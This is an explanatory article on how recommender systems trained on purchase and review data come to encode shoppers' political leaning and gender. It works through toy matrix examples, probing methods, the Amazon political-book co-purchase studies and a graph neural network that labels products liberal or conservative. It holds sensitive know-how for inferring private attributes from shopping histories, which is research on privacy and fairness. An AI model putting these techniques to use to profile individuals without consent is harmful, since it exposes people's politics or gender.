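# How recommenders built on purchase data learn political and demographic attributes, and whether they steer shoppers by them

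## How a recommender can learn an attribute nobody gave it

A recommender system is software that chooses a few items from a large catalogue to show a particular person. Shops, streaming services and social networks all use recommenders. Many work mainly from behaviour, such as which books people bought or how they rated films, and need no description of the customer. But people's politics, gender and age affect what they buy, so a model that fits purchases closely can end up arranging products and customers by those traits without being given them. A trait that people may wish to withhold, or that the law protects, is called a sensitive attribute. Common examples are political opinion, ethnicity and health.

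There are three separate questions: whether a recommender has learned such an attribute, whether anyone could extract it, and whether customers see different products because of it. Commentators often treat evidence on one as if it settled the others.

### From receipts to recommendations

A recommender built on purchase data starts with a user-item table, which has a row for each customer and a column for each product. Each cell holds a 1 if the customer bought the product and a 0 otherwise. Almost all the cells are 0. When *Amazon.com Recommendations* (Linden, Smith and York, 2003) described Amazon's method, the company had more than 29 million customers and several million items, and most of those customers had bought very little.

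Collaborative filtering predicts the next purchase from this table alone, with no information about what the products are or who the customers are. In *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) describe it as a major attraction that the approach works in any domain and picks up aspects of the data that are hard to profile by hand. Those aspects can include a trait that the shop never recorded.

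A recommender can also use a co-purchase graph, which leaves out the customers and links two products when the same people bought both. In *Graph Neural Network for Product Recommendation on the Amazon Co-purchase Graph*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used one with 548,552 products and 1,788,725 links, which they describe as having no user-specific data. The links still come from people's choices, so whatever shaped those choices can shape the graph.

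Amazon's own method, item-to-item collaborative filtering, builds something close to this graph. Linden and colleagues designed it to find similar products, whereas earlier systems found customers who resembled the visitor and suggested what those customers had bought. For each product, the program goes through every customer who bought it and records the other products in their histories. It then computes a similarity for each recorded pair. The resulting table of similar items is built offline, so when a visitor arrives, the program only has to look up the items similar to each of the visitor's purchases, pool them, and recommend the most popular or most strongly correlated. Two or three past purchases are enough for it to make recommendations.

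The usual similarity measure is the cosine of the angle between two columns of the user-item table. For yes-or-no purchases it comes to

$$\text{similarity}(i,j)=\frac{n_{ij}}{\sqrt{n_i\,n_j}}$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of people who bought both products and $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the numbers who bought each. The division matters. With raw counts, according to Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon's recommendation algorithm*, an account on the company's research site, bestsellers such as Harry Potter books and bin bags would top everyone's list. Amazon's researchers therefore called B related to A when buyers of A were likelier to buy B than the average customer was.

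The team took years to find a flaw in that measure. People who buy a lot are more likely to have bought both A and B, so the two products looked related even when all they shared was heavy shoppers. The team fixed this by adjusting for how much each customer buys. As in all the other cases, a customer trait that nobody had entered as a trait had affected which products looked related.

Matrix factorisation compresses the table. Each user $u$ gets a short list of numbers $p_u$, and each item $i$ gets a list $q_i$ of the same length. These lists are the embeddings. To predict how much a user will like an item, the model multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results, which is the dot product $q_i\cdot p_u$. Koren and colleagues describe models with some 20 to 100 numbers per list. Training looks for the lists that minimise

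$$\sum (r_{ui}-q_i\cdot p_u)^2+\lambda\left(\lVert q_i\rVert^2+\lVert p_u\rVert^2\right)$$

where $r_{ui}$ is what the user actually did and $\lambda$ sets a penalty on large numbers, so that the model doesn't memorise noise. In one common procedure the program takes the known ratings one at a time, computes its error, and nudges both lists to shrink it. Nobody decides in advance what any position in the list should mean.

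A graph neural network computes each node's embedding by combining the embeddings of the nodes linked to it, usually over a few rounds. Two products can therefore get similar embeddings because they share a neighbourhood in the graph, even if hardly anyone bought both.

### Four shoppers and five products

In a toy example, shoppers 1 and 2 buy products a, b and e, and shoppers 3 and 4 buy c, d and e.

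| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shopper 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shopper 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shopper 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If we call this table $R$, multiplying its transpose by $R$ gives the co-purchase matrix $C=R^{\mathsf T}R$. Each off-diagonal entry counts the shoppers who bought both products, and each diagonal entry counts the buyers of one product.

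| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| b | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| e | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

An eigenvector of $C$ is a list of numbers, one per product, that keeps its proportions when $C$ multiplies it. Its eigenvalue is the factor by which $C$ scales the list, and a list with a larger eigenvalue accounts for more of the pattern in the purchases.

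For the list (1, 1, 1, 1, 2), the row for a gives 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 8, and so do the rows for b, c and d. The row for e gives 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 8 = 16. The result is (8, 8, 8, 8, 16), which is 8 times the original list. The list simply reflects popularity, since product e has four buyers and the others have two each.

The list (1, 1, −1, −1, 0) is also an eigenvector, with eigenvalue 4. Multiplying $C$ by it gives 2 + 2 = 4 in the rows for a and b, −4 in the rows for c and d, and 0 in the row for e. The eigenvalues must add up to 12, the sum of the numbers on the diagonal of $C$. Since 8 and 4 already make 12, the other three are zero, and the table contains no other patterns.

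The list with eigenvalue 4 puts a and b at one end, c and d at the other, and e, which everybody buys, in the middle. Adding up the numbers for the items each shopper bought gives 2 for shoppers 1 and 2 and −2 for shoppers 3 and 4. The list therefore separates the shoppers into groups as well, even though the input had no column for group membership.

A model can use this split to predict purchases more accurately. If it keeps only one number per shopper and one per product, the best it can do is predict from popularity, giving every shopper a 1 for e and ½ for each other product. Those predictions are off by ½ in 16 of the 20 cells, for a total squared error of 4. With a second number for each shopper and each product, the model can add ½ to its predictions for a and b and subtract ½ from those for c and d for shoppers 1 and 2, and do the reverse for shoppers 3 and 4. This reduces the error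 to zero.

Popularity is the leading direction in real data too. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, trained three kinds of recommender on three datasets and extracted the leading direction of the predicted scores, the counterpart of our list (1, 1, 1, 1, 2). Its cosine similarity with item popularity was consistently above 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* (2025) traces the effect to training, where everyone who chose an item pulls its embedding towards their own, so a popular item gets a larger pull. Lin and colleagues' theory of the match assumes that popularity follows a power law, with a few huge hits and a long, regular tail. Lyubinin (2025) shows in *Popularity Bias Alignment Estimates* that the alignment can be weaker when popularity doesn't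 follow a power law. Still, anyone looking for politics or gender in a model of purchases should usually expect to find it below the leading direction.

### Calling the split political

Nothing in the example is political so far. Products a and b could be books by left-wing senators, nappies and baby wipes, or whatever the branch in one town happened to stock. The signs are also arbitrary, since (−1, −1, 1, 1, 0) is an equally good eigenvector. Labelling one end left and the other right requires information from outside the table.

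Checking whether a split among shoppers is political requires other information, such as their party registration or a classification of the products by someone who has not seen the purchases. The labels then have to match the split more often than they would by chance. Four shoppers are too few to show this, because two left and two right labels assigned at random will match the split one time in three. With thousands of shoppers, chance is no longer a concern, but a split that follows party may follow age, region or religion just as well. Calling the split political becomes reasonable if it still separates left from right among people of the same age in the same place, though even then the label describes an association.

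A famous axis from real data shows how easily researchers can skip the step of comparing an axis with people's known attributes. Koren and colleagues factorised the data that Netflix had released for a public competition, which held more than 100 million star ratings of some 17,000 films by about 500,000 anonymous customers. The first factor ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films aimed at a male or adolescent audience, such as *Half Baked* and *Freddy vs. Jason*, to serious dramas and comedies with strong female leads, such as *Sophie's Choice* and *Moonstruck*. This factor probably came first, ahead of popularity, because star ratings record how much people liked a film rather than how many had seen it. Koren and colleagues read the axis as gender from the titles alone, without comparing it with any viewer's gender. It does look very much like gender, but it might as easily be age. The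 same article's much-reproduced diagram, whose horizontal axis runs from films "geared toward females" to films "geared toward males", is a made-up illustration.

### What has to be true for this to happen

A recommender can learn an attribute this way only if the attribute is correlated with purchases. If each pair in the example contained one left-wing and one right-wing shopper, the same split would appear, but we couldn't infer anyone's politics from it.

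The model keeps a correlated pattern only if it improves prediction by more than the penalty it adds. The penalty $\lambda$ applies to every direction the model keeps. In the example, if the error covers all twenty cells and the penalty counts each list once, any $\lambda$ between 2 and about 2.83 (the square roots of the two eigenvalues) removes the split but keeps popularity. A real model can lose an attribute that affects only a few rarely bought products in the same way, even if the attribute predicts those few purchases very well.

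The model also needs enough dimensions to represent the attribute. With one number per product, there was room only for popularity. Lin and colleagues found a milder form of this in practice. The fewer dimensions a model had, the more its leading direction dominated and the more its recommendations favoured popular items. Short training had a similar effect, because the leading direction grows quickly and the others slowly, so many of them were still far from their final size when training stopped. On Douban, a Chinese review site, the most popular fifth of items drew 86.3 per cent of interactions but filled more than 99.7 per cent of recommendation slots under matrix factorisation. A small or briefly trained recommender may therefore carry little trace of its users' politics because it hasn't learned much about them. But companies have a commercial reason to use larger models. In the Netflix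 data, Koren and colleagues got better predictions from every type of model as they added dimensions. Item-to-item filtering isn't limited by the number of dimensions, because it keeps a separate entry for every pair of products instead of compressing the data.

### Why deleting the column doesn't help

A shop that holds its customers' gender or party might delete that column before training, an approach researchers call fairness through unawareness. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) summarizes the literature as finding that this generally does not prevent discrimination, because other variables, known as proxies, can encode group membership. The split in the four-shopper table appeared even though the table never had such a column.

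A recommender can learn an attribute from many weak proxies. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. You can infer almost nothing about a person from one such visit, but a browsing history contains many such hints. Suppose each of a set of products is bought by 55 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of the other, and each purchase is independent of the rest. Guessing a person's group from one product succeeds 55 per cent of the time. Guessing by whether the person bought more than half of the products succeeds about 84 per cent of the time with 101 products and about 98 per cent with 401. Real purchases overlap (someone with one cookbook tends to own others), so accuracy still rises with more products, but more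 slowly than this.

In *Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias in Latent Factor Recommendation*, Beattie, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a production-level podcast recommender at Spotify twice, once with users' gender as an input and once without. They then trained a simple classifier to tell men from women by their embeddings. It was right 99.3 per cent of the time when gender was an input and about 82 per cent when it wasn't. The sample had equal numbers of men and women, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Without gender as an input, the classifier therefore kept roughly two thirds of its advantage over guessing, because the recommender could still learn about gender from what people listened to.

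The same study distinguishes between users, who can have a gender, and podcasts, which can only have a measurable association with one. For products bought in a shop, the equivalent association describes the buyers as a group and supports only a limited conclusion about any one of them. If 70 per cent of a novel's buyers are on the left, the novel's lean may be beyond doubt, but a guess that a given buyer is on the left will still be wrong three times in ten, sometimes because the buyer bought it as a present. Books complicate this further because their content can be political whoever buys them, as with a senator's memoir, whereas a brand of boots has a political lean only if its customers do. Evidence that a model arranges products by politics therefore does not establish that it can infer a shopper's politics.

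### Encoded, readable, used

An attribute is encoded when the embeddings differ systematically between groups, such as conservatives and liberals. It is readable when someone can extract it from the embeddings, and it is used when it changes the recommendations. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Showing that an attribute is encoded requires labels from outside the model and a comparison with chance, as with the party registrations above. Looking only for a single number in the embedding that tracks the attribute can miss it. For example, the four-shopper table has another exact factorisation, in which shoppers 1 and 2 get (1, 0), shoppers 3 and 4 get (0, 1), products a and b get (1, 0), c and d get (0, 1), and e gets (1, 1). Neither number alone represents popularity or the split, but subtracting the second from the first recovers the split.

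Researchers find such combinations with a probe, a simple model trained to predict an attribute from embeddings. The Spotify classifier was a probe. A probe has to be tested on people or products that were not in its training data, because it may have memorised the answers for those that were. If it succeeds, the attribute can be read from the embeddings by anyone with the same access. An engineer with all the embeddings and a few thousand labelled users can read things that a customer looking at a list of suggestions cannot. Failure proves less than success, because a simple probe will miss an attribute that the embeddings encode in a complicated way.

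Accuracy is a poor score for a probe when the groups differ in size. If one customer in twenty belongs to a minority, a probe that always predicts "no" is right 95 per cent of the time even though it has learned nothing. Researchers therefore often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the probe gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a probe for conservatism gives two conservatives scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two liberals scores of 0.6 and 0.1. The conservative scores higher in three of the four possible conservative-liberal pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

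Even a very high AUC for predicting an attribute doesn't show that a recommender uses it. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with variations on a real case, the American retailer Target, which predicted from shopping histories which customers were pregnant and marketed baby items to them. A second, hypothetical retailer could make the same prediction from its records, but it chooses advertisements based on purchases unrelated to pregnancy, so it doesn't use the attribute. A third, more devious retailer targets pregnant customers through their purchases, but also sends baby advertisements to people who are not pregnant and rarely look at its mailings. Across all its customers, pregnancy and advertisements are then uncorrelated, just as they are for the second retailer, even though it bases part of its marketing on a stand-in for pregnancy.

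Correlations in the output therefore can't establish whether a recommender uses a protected attribute. Under the definition Datta and colleagues propose, a program does so only if some intermediate step is strongly associated with the attribute and also affects the result. Checking this requires access to the program. For a recommender built on embeddings, the corresponding test is to alter the part that carries the attribute, leave the rest alone, and see whether the recommendations change. In the four-shopper model they would change, because shopper 1's scores for b and c both become ½ without the split, but this doesn't show whether anyone would buy different things. If the altered part tracks region as closely as it tracks party, the test shows only that the recommender relies on something the two have in common, and identifying it as politics still depends on the outside labels.

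## Political books in the "also bought" lists of Amazon and Barnes and Noble

A left-right split is easy to look for in political books, because researchers can usually label the books from their descriptions, without knowing who bought them. The purchase patterns were also partly public, because for years Amazon's product pages carried a list headed "Customers Who Bought This Item Also Bought", and anyone could follow these lists from book to book.

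### Krebs's maps

Valdis Krebs, a network analyst, used "also bought" lists to map political books in early 2003. According to Joho the Blog's *Mapping What We Read* (2003), he started from books with obvious politics, such as Michael Moore's *Stupid White Men* and Ann Coulter's *Slander*, and followed their lists to other books. The books fell into two clusters, and only one title, Bernard Lewis's *What Went Wrong?*, belonged to both. According to a reply under the post, apparently by Krebs, a program laid out the network from the links, and the colours, red for the right and blue for the left, were added afterwards. The colours therefore only show which cluster a book was in and can't confirm that the clusters are political. Samuel Huntington's *The Clash of Civilizations*, which one surprised reader called very conservative, was in the left cluster.

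Krebs began his 2004 map with the political books on the *New York Times* bestseller list. igraphwalshdata's *Political Books Social Network Data*, the documentation for a public copy of the data, lists 105 books and 441 links from Amazon and Barnes and Noble. *reading as ideological affirmation* (2004) reproduces a passage in which Krebs explains that he removed books with only one or two links, a rule that would have excluded a book with one link to each political side.

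The physicist Mark Newman used the books' descriptions and reviews to label 49 as conservative, 43 as liberal and 13 as neutral, according to *Community Detection using a Measure of Global Influence* (2008). In *Modularity and community structure in networks*, Newman then gave an algorithm the links without the labels. It looks for groups of books with more links among them than expected by chance. If two books have $k_i$ and $k_j$ links in a network of $m$ links, the number expected between them is $k_ik_j/2m$. The algorithm subtracts this from the actual number for each pair and splits the books by the leading eigenvector of the resulting matrix. The subtraction removes the effect of popularity. In the four-shopper table, it eliminates the pattern (1, 1, 1, 1, 2) and leaves only (1, 1, −1, −1, 0).

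The algorithm divided Krebs's books into four groups. One was almost entirely liberal, another was almost entirely conservative, and the other two contained most of the centrist books. A different algorithm, in *A Statistical Modelling Approach to Detecting Community in Networks* (2014), grouped only 3 of the 92 liberal and conservative books with the opposing side.

The split was sharper in some years than in others. Krebs's 2008 map had no links between red and blue books, but by 2012 a few titles connected them again, according to *2012 Political Book Network* (2012). One was *The Little Blue Book*, a handbook for progressives on arguing with the right.

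### From two seed books to 1.3 million titles

In *Millions of online book co-purchases reveal partisan differences*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2017) extended Krebs's approach to nearly every book they could reach on Amazon. In spring 2013 they started from two books, Barack Obama's *Dreams from My Father* and Mitt Romney's *No Apology*. They recorded the "also bought" list on each book's page, which could hold up to 100 titles, then did the same for every title on it until no new books turned up. They counted two books as linked if either appeared on the other's list. After merging editions of the same book, they had 1,303,504 titles and 26,467,385 links, or about 41 links per title.

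The team drew candidate political books from Amazon's "Liberalism & Conservatism" category, 20 overlapping categories, and the works of prominent politicians. At least two coders judged each book from its Amazon page, and another broke ties. They labeled a book only if it took a position on a partisan issue and was consistently liberal or conservative. The first two coders agreed on 83.5 per cent of the books in the main category and 70 per cent of those in the overlapping ones. The team kept 673 conservative and 583 liberal books and discarded 2,274 as indeterminate. The Amazon page also showed the "also bought" list, so the links between books could have influenced the labels that were meant to test them.

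Conservative and liberal books hardly mixed. Shi and colleagues report that 97.2 per cent of conservative books linked to other conservative books and 93.7 per cent of liberal books to other liberal ones. These are shares of books, so they don't show how many individual links crossed between the sides. In a more informative test, the team set aside each book's label and guessed it from the labels of the political books it was linked to. The guess matched the coders' label for over 96 per cent of the books, whereas guessing "conservative" every time would have been right for 54 per cent.

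The exceptions make sense, since some of the conservative books that appeared among liberal ones were by moderate Republicans critical of the religious right. Saul Alinsky's *Rules for Radicals*, a left-wing manual on community organising, appeared among conservative books, and activists in the conservative Tea Party movement had taken it up for its tactics.

Amazon's lists therefore encoded political leaning, and anyone with some labelled books could use the lists to infer the leaning of other books. But the 96 per cent figure applies only to books whose politics were clear. The team had excluded nearly two thirds of the candidates, which the links would probably have classified less accurately.

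### Relevance, alignment and polarisation

Shi and colleagues then asked how political books connected to other subjects, using three measures.

Political relevance is the share of a topic's links that go to political books, adjusted for small samples. Say a topic has $K$ links to other topics, $X$ of them to political books. Across the whole network there are $m$ links between topics, and $k_{\text{pol}}$ of them attach to political books. Then

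$$\text{relevance}=\frac{X+d\,k_{\text{pol}}/m}{K+d}$$

The formula treats the topic as if it had $d$ extra links that were political at the average rate. The team set $d$ to the average number of political links per topic. Without the adjustment, a topic whose only link was political would get the maximum score of 1.

Political alignment is the share of a topic's political links that go to conservative books, with the same kind of adjustment:

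$$\text{alignment}=\frac{X_{\text{con}}+d\,k_{\text{con}}/(k_{\text{con}}+k_{\text{lib}})}{X+d}$$

Here $X_{\text{con}}$ counts the topic's links to conservative books, and $k_{\text{con}}$ and $k_{\text{lib}}$ count all the links attached to conservative and liberal books. Because conservative books had more links overall, a topic with no lean would still score above 0.5. Shi and colleagues therefore stretched the scale so that the average share, $k_{\text{con}}/(k_{\text{con}}+k_{\text{lib}})$, became 0.5, while 0 and 1 stayed where they were. In *Millions of Co-purchases and Reviews Reveal the Spread of Polarization*, Ruch, Decter-Frain and Batra (2022) trained a neural network on the same labelled books and built a later Amazon network, in which conservative products had 65 per cent of the political links. On an unstretched scale, a topic at 0.6 in that network would look conservative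 even though it leaned less that way than average.

Suppose a topic has 980 links, of which 24 go to conservative books and 6 to liberal ones. If $d$ is 20, 1 per cent of all links are political and 60 per cent of those are conservative, then the topic's relevance is (30 + 0.2)/1000, or about 0.03. Its alignment is (24 + 12)/50 = 0.72, because the adjustment lowers it from the raw share of 0.8. On the stretched scale, the alignment is 0.65.

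A topic can score 0.5 on alignment because both sides buy the same books or because they buy different ones. Polarisation separates these cases. The overlap $o$ is the number of books in the topic linked to both sides, divided by the number linked to either. To find out what overlap to expect by chance, the team reassigned each political link to a random book among those in the topic that had political links, and repeated this 100 times. With $O$ for the overlap in these shuffled networks,

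$$\text{polarisation}=\frac{E[O]-o}{\sqrt{\operatorname{var}[O]}}$$

Suppose the 30 political links in the example are spread over ten books, two of which are linked to both sides, so the overlap is 0.2. Shuffling gives an average overlap of about 0.45 with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the polarisation score is about 2.5. With four times as many books and links in the same proportions, the standard deviation would halve and the score would double to about 5. Scores are therefore hard to compare between topics, because a large topic can score higher than a small one that is just as divided.

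### Which science books go with which politics

The team sorted 428,433 science titles into 27 disciplines, counting law and history as science, and compared them with 494,278 books on the arts, sports, literature and religion. Political books had more links to science than to these other subjects, largely because of the social sciences and humanities. The physical and life sciences were about as relevant to politics as the non-science topics, though more polarised than arts and sports.

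The broad groups showed little overall lean, with alignment scores from 0.48 for the physical sciences to 0.54 for the humanities. Individual disciplines varied much more. Zoology (0.21), astronomy (0.26) and anthropology (0.32) leaned liberal, while medicine scored 0.56 and climatology 0.73. Most disciplines with a balanced score were still divided, with the two sides linked to different books. Palaeontology was one of the few where the two sides shared titles.

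Shi and colleagues suggest that conservative readers prefer applied science and liberal readers prefer basic science. They measured how applied a field was by comparing how often patents cited its journals with the number expected from citations in other fields' articles. Across sub-disciplines, this measure correlated at 0.43 with conservative alignment. Organic chemistry, the most applied sub-discipline, scored 0.75 on alignment.

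That moderate correlation leaves about four fifths of the variation in alignment unexplained, and some disciplines fit the explanation badly. Engineering is highly applied, yet at 0.25 it leaned further to the liberal side than any other physical science. Climatology's conservative score might have more to do with books disputing climate change than with practical uses.

In most disciplines, liberal books were linked to more science titles per book than conservative books were. In climatology, environmental science, political science and biology, the science books linked to conservative ones were towards the edge of the network, with few links to the rest of their field. Leaving out academic publishers didn't change this.

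### What an "also bought" link measures

Shi and colleagues call their links co-purchases, but the links come from lists that a recommender produced. Ruch and colleagues describe such links as platform-level recommendations. The lists differ from purchase records in several ways, all of which could make the split look sharper than it was.

The "also bought" lists were cut off at a maximum length. A reader commenting on John Q's *Reading from left to right* (2004) objected to Krebs's map for this reason, guessing that Amazon published only the strongest links and left out many centrist ones. The cutoff can have a large effect. Suppose buyers of some book have a 2 per cent chance of buying each of 100 conservative titles and a 1.9 per cent chance of buying each of 100 liberal titles, all equally popular with customers in general. A list of the 100 strongest links would be entirely conservative,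 even though 49 per cent of these buyers' purchases among the 200 titles were liberal.

The lists also understate what the two sides have in common. Amazon's measure of relatedness discounts general popularity, according to Amazon Science, so a bestseller that liberals and conservatives both buy at the average rate isn't related to either side's books. Joho the Blog wondered in 2003 whether left and right were both reading *Harry Potter*, but Amazon's lists were unlikely to show it even if they were.

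Finally, shoppers saw the lists and could buy from them, which would strengthen the links that produced the lists. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the pattern may come partly from readers' preferences and partly from recommendations that reinforced them, but their data can't show how much comes from each. Krebs's map had the same problem. In 2004 the *New York Times* presented it as support for the idea that media and the internet had fostered polarisation. Rosenberg (2004) replied in *Spot the fallacy* that the map showed a divided readership but did little to explain why it was divided.

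These problems are serious for anyone using the lists to study readers. They matter less for studying recommenders, because the lists are direct evidence of what Amazon showed people. Someone looking at a conservative book in 2013 would typically have seen more conservative than liberal titles among the suggestions. The lists don't show whether that changed what anyone bought.

### The same books at Barnes and Noble

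Shi and colleagues looked up the same political and science books at Barnes and Noble, which had its own recommender. Only 9 per cent of Amazon's "also bought" links appeared there, and 21 per cent of Barnes and Noble's appeared at Amazon. Yet the number of political links per book correlated at 0.60 between the stores. The topic scores agreed more closely, with correlations of 0.76 for alignment and 0.97 for polarisation.

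Amazon and Barnes and Noble could link a book to different titles that have the same political leaning. For example, if a zoology book's buyers lean liberal, the two stores may list it with different liberal books.

Of the three correlations, the 0.76 is the most useful evidence of this, because alignment compares links to the two sides and doesn't automatically rise with a book's popularity or a topic's size. The 0.60 is based on the number of political links on either side, and a popular book may have many of them in both stores simply because it appears on more lists. The 0.97 could partly reflect the size of the topics, since large ones tend to score higher on polarisation wherever the data come from.

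The replication makes it unlikely that the left-right pattern was a quirk of Amazon's software or customers. It doesn't settle whether recommendations influenced the purchases they were built from, although Shi and colleagues argue that it eases this concern. The two stores' lists would agree whether the stores nudged buyers towards like-minded books or only reflected what buyers already wanted. Telling these explanations apart requires an experiment that varies what shoppers see, and Shi and colleagues call for randomised trials.

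Repeating the original study would now be difficult. Kaziukėnas reports in *Amazon Is Replacing Product Suggestions With Ads* that sponsored products had taken over much of the space once used for "also bought" lists. A network built from those placements would partly reflect what advertisers paid for.

### Books and buyers

Krebs's map links two books when enough people bought both for a store to list them together. It doesn't show the buyers themselves, what else they bought, or what they thought of either book. One commenter on the 2003 map, for example, owned *The Clash of Civilizations* and used it to teach against its conclusions. The *New York Times* caption to Krebs's map, quoted in *Jon Udell notes interesting piece in NYT*, nevertheless described what buyers of liberal and conservative books tend to buy.

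Shi and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about the politics of science readers. They had no individual purchase histories, so they couldn't check whether the split holds among buyers of the same age and region. However, someone who watches "also bought" lists change over time can sometimes work out what a particular customer bought.

The results also cover only people who buy political books online. Someone who buys zoology books and never a political one has no influence on zoology's alignment score, which depends entirely on links to political books. Such links were rare, making up no more than about 1.4 per cent of the total in any of the broad groups, from the physical sciences to religion. Zoology's liberal score is therefore very weak evidence of the politics of a typical person who buys a book about animals.

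## A graph neural network that sorted Amazon products by politics

Zoology's alignment score came entirely from zoology books with direct links to political books. Most products have no such link, but they may be linked to a product that does. For example, people who buy a camouflage jacket might also buy a particular military history book, and that book's buyers might also buy conservative memoirs. Ruch, Decter-Frain and Batra trained a graph neural network to use chains like this across Amazon's catalogue, and used it to label products as liberal, conservative or non-political. It labelled juicers liberal and hunting tripods conservative.

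### Lifestyle politics before the Amazon study

Sociologists call it lifestyle politics when products or habits that are not political in themselves align with one political camp. DellaPosta, Shi and Macy (2015) looked for it in the General Social Survey, which has questioned Americans for more than 40 years, and found 14,436 statistically significant lifestyle correlations. Some were predictable, such as lower gun ownership among liberals. Less predictably, liberals were more likely to read horoscopes, and conservatives were more likely to say that a child could have made modern art. Much of the link between politics and lifestyle remained after accounting for differences in age, schooling, ethnicity and similar traits.

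Their article, *Why do liberals drink lattes?* (2015), explains the rest with a simulation. Simulated people interacted more with those who resembled them and copied the opinions of those they interacted with. Unrelated opinions ended up aligned, and even a tiny demographic difference grew into a wide divide. The simulation shows only that this could happen, and the survey couldn't settle whether liberals drink more lattes. But if the explanation is right, a product's political lean can be nearly accidental. Nobody could work out such a lean from what the product does, so a computer would have to learn it from data on who buys what.

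Twitter supplied data of that kind. Shi, Mast and colleagues (2017), in *Cultural Fault Lines and Political Polarization*, collected the followers of 553 members of Congress and looked at which musicians, restaurants and companies the same people followed. For an account $i$ and a politician $j$ they computed the lift,

$$L_{ij}=\frac{P(i\cap j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

which compares the share of users who follow both with the share expected by chance. If 10 per cent of users follow a singer and 2 per cent follow a senator, chance alone gives an overlap of 0.2 per cent, so an actual overlap of 0.4 per cent is a lift of 2. The singer's political score is then the average of the politicians' left-right voting scores, weighted by lift.

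The team compared these scores with outside evidence. The correlation was 0.98 for 35 political pundits, 0.75 for 66 musicians who had endorsed presidential candidates, and 0.66 for 24 restaurant chains whose customers a marketing firm had surveyed. Restaurants are the closest of these to ordinary products, and their scores leave more than half of the variation in their customers' politics unexplained.

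### The graph and its seed books

Ruch, Decter-Frain and Batra started with Amazon data from 1996 to 2014, which covered 82.5 million reviews of 9.5 million products. They sampled a graph of 21.8 million entities, mainly products and their reviewers, with 234.6 million links. Some links join a reviewer to a product, and others join two products that Amazon listed together. Two products reviewed by the same person are therefore connected by two links through that reviewer.

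A review is an imperfect stand-in for a purchase. A liberal who gives an Ann Coulter book one star still links that book to everything else they have reviewed. Ruch, Decter-Frain and Batra suggest treating hostile reviews as negative ties in future work.

The initial political information came from 1,116 books labelled liberal or conservative, which the team took from the 2017 study of "also bought" lists. These books made up about one in 20,000 of the entities in the graph. Training a model this way, on a few labelled cases among many unlabelled ones, is called semi-supervised learning.

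### How the network reaches a label

The team used a relational graph convolutional network, a design that Schlichtkrull, van den Berg and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Relational Data with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced for graphs with several kinds of link. Each node has a list of numbers, and each layer of the network updates the list using the node's neighbours:

$$m_{i,r}=\frac{1}{c_{i,r}}\sum_{j\in N_r(i)}h_j,\qquad h_i'=\sigma\Big(W_0\,h_i+\sum_r W_r\,m_{i,r}\Big)$$

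Here $h_i$ is the list for node $i$ before the layer, and $h_i'$ is the list after it. $N_r(i)$ is the set of nodes joined to $i$ by links of type $r$. The constant $c_{i,r}$ is usually the number of those nodes, which makes $m_{i,r}$ the average of their lists. Each link type has its own matrix $W_r$ to transform the input from those nodes, so a reviewer and a co-purchased product can affect a node differently. The matrix $W_0$ transforms the node's own list, $h_i$, which also contributes to $h_i'$. The symbol $\sigma$ is a simple function applied to each number, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each layer has its own matrices, and training sets their values.

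Schlichtkrull and colleagues use the term "messages" for the information that passes between neighbours. The effect of these messages is easier to see with single scores and plain averages. Suppose a conservative seed book has a score of +1, a liberal one has −1, and everything else starts at 0. A military history is linked to two conservative memoirs, one liberal memoir and a camouflage jacket. The jacket is also linked to a tent, which has no other links. In each round, the seed books keep their scores, and every other product takes the average of its neighbours' scores from the round before.

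| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military history | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Camouflage jacket | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Tent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |

In round 1 the history gets (1 + 1 − 1 + 0)/4 = 0.25. In round 2 the jacket gets (0.25 + 0)/2 = 0.125. The tent is three links from the memoirs, so their influence reaches it only in round 3, and a lantern linked only to the tent would still be at 0. (The history's small rise in round 3 is its own influence coming back from the jacket.)

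Each layer of the network performs one round. The Amazon network had three layers, so it could use information from up to three links away. For example, a product could pick up a political signal if one of its reviewers had also reviewed something that people buy alongside a political book.

The real network differs from the example in one important way, which is that labels do not travel along the links. In the classifier that Schlichtkrull and colleagues describe, the last layer turns each node's numbers into probabilities for the possible classes, and the labels enter only when training compares those probabilities with the right answers. Training minimises

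$$\mathcal L=-\sum_{i\in\mathcal Y}\sum_k t_{ik}\ln p_{ik}$$

where $\mathcal Y$ is the set of labelled nodes, $p_{ik}$ is the predicted probability that node $i$ belongs to class $k$, and $t_{ik}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. A conservative book that gets a probability of 0.9 of being conservative adds about 0.11 to the loss, and one that gets 0.1 adds about 2.3. Unlabelled products add nothing. The network classifies them with the matrices it learned from the labelled ones, so a jacket comes out conservative if its surroundings produce numbers like those of a conservative book.

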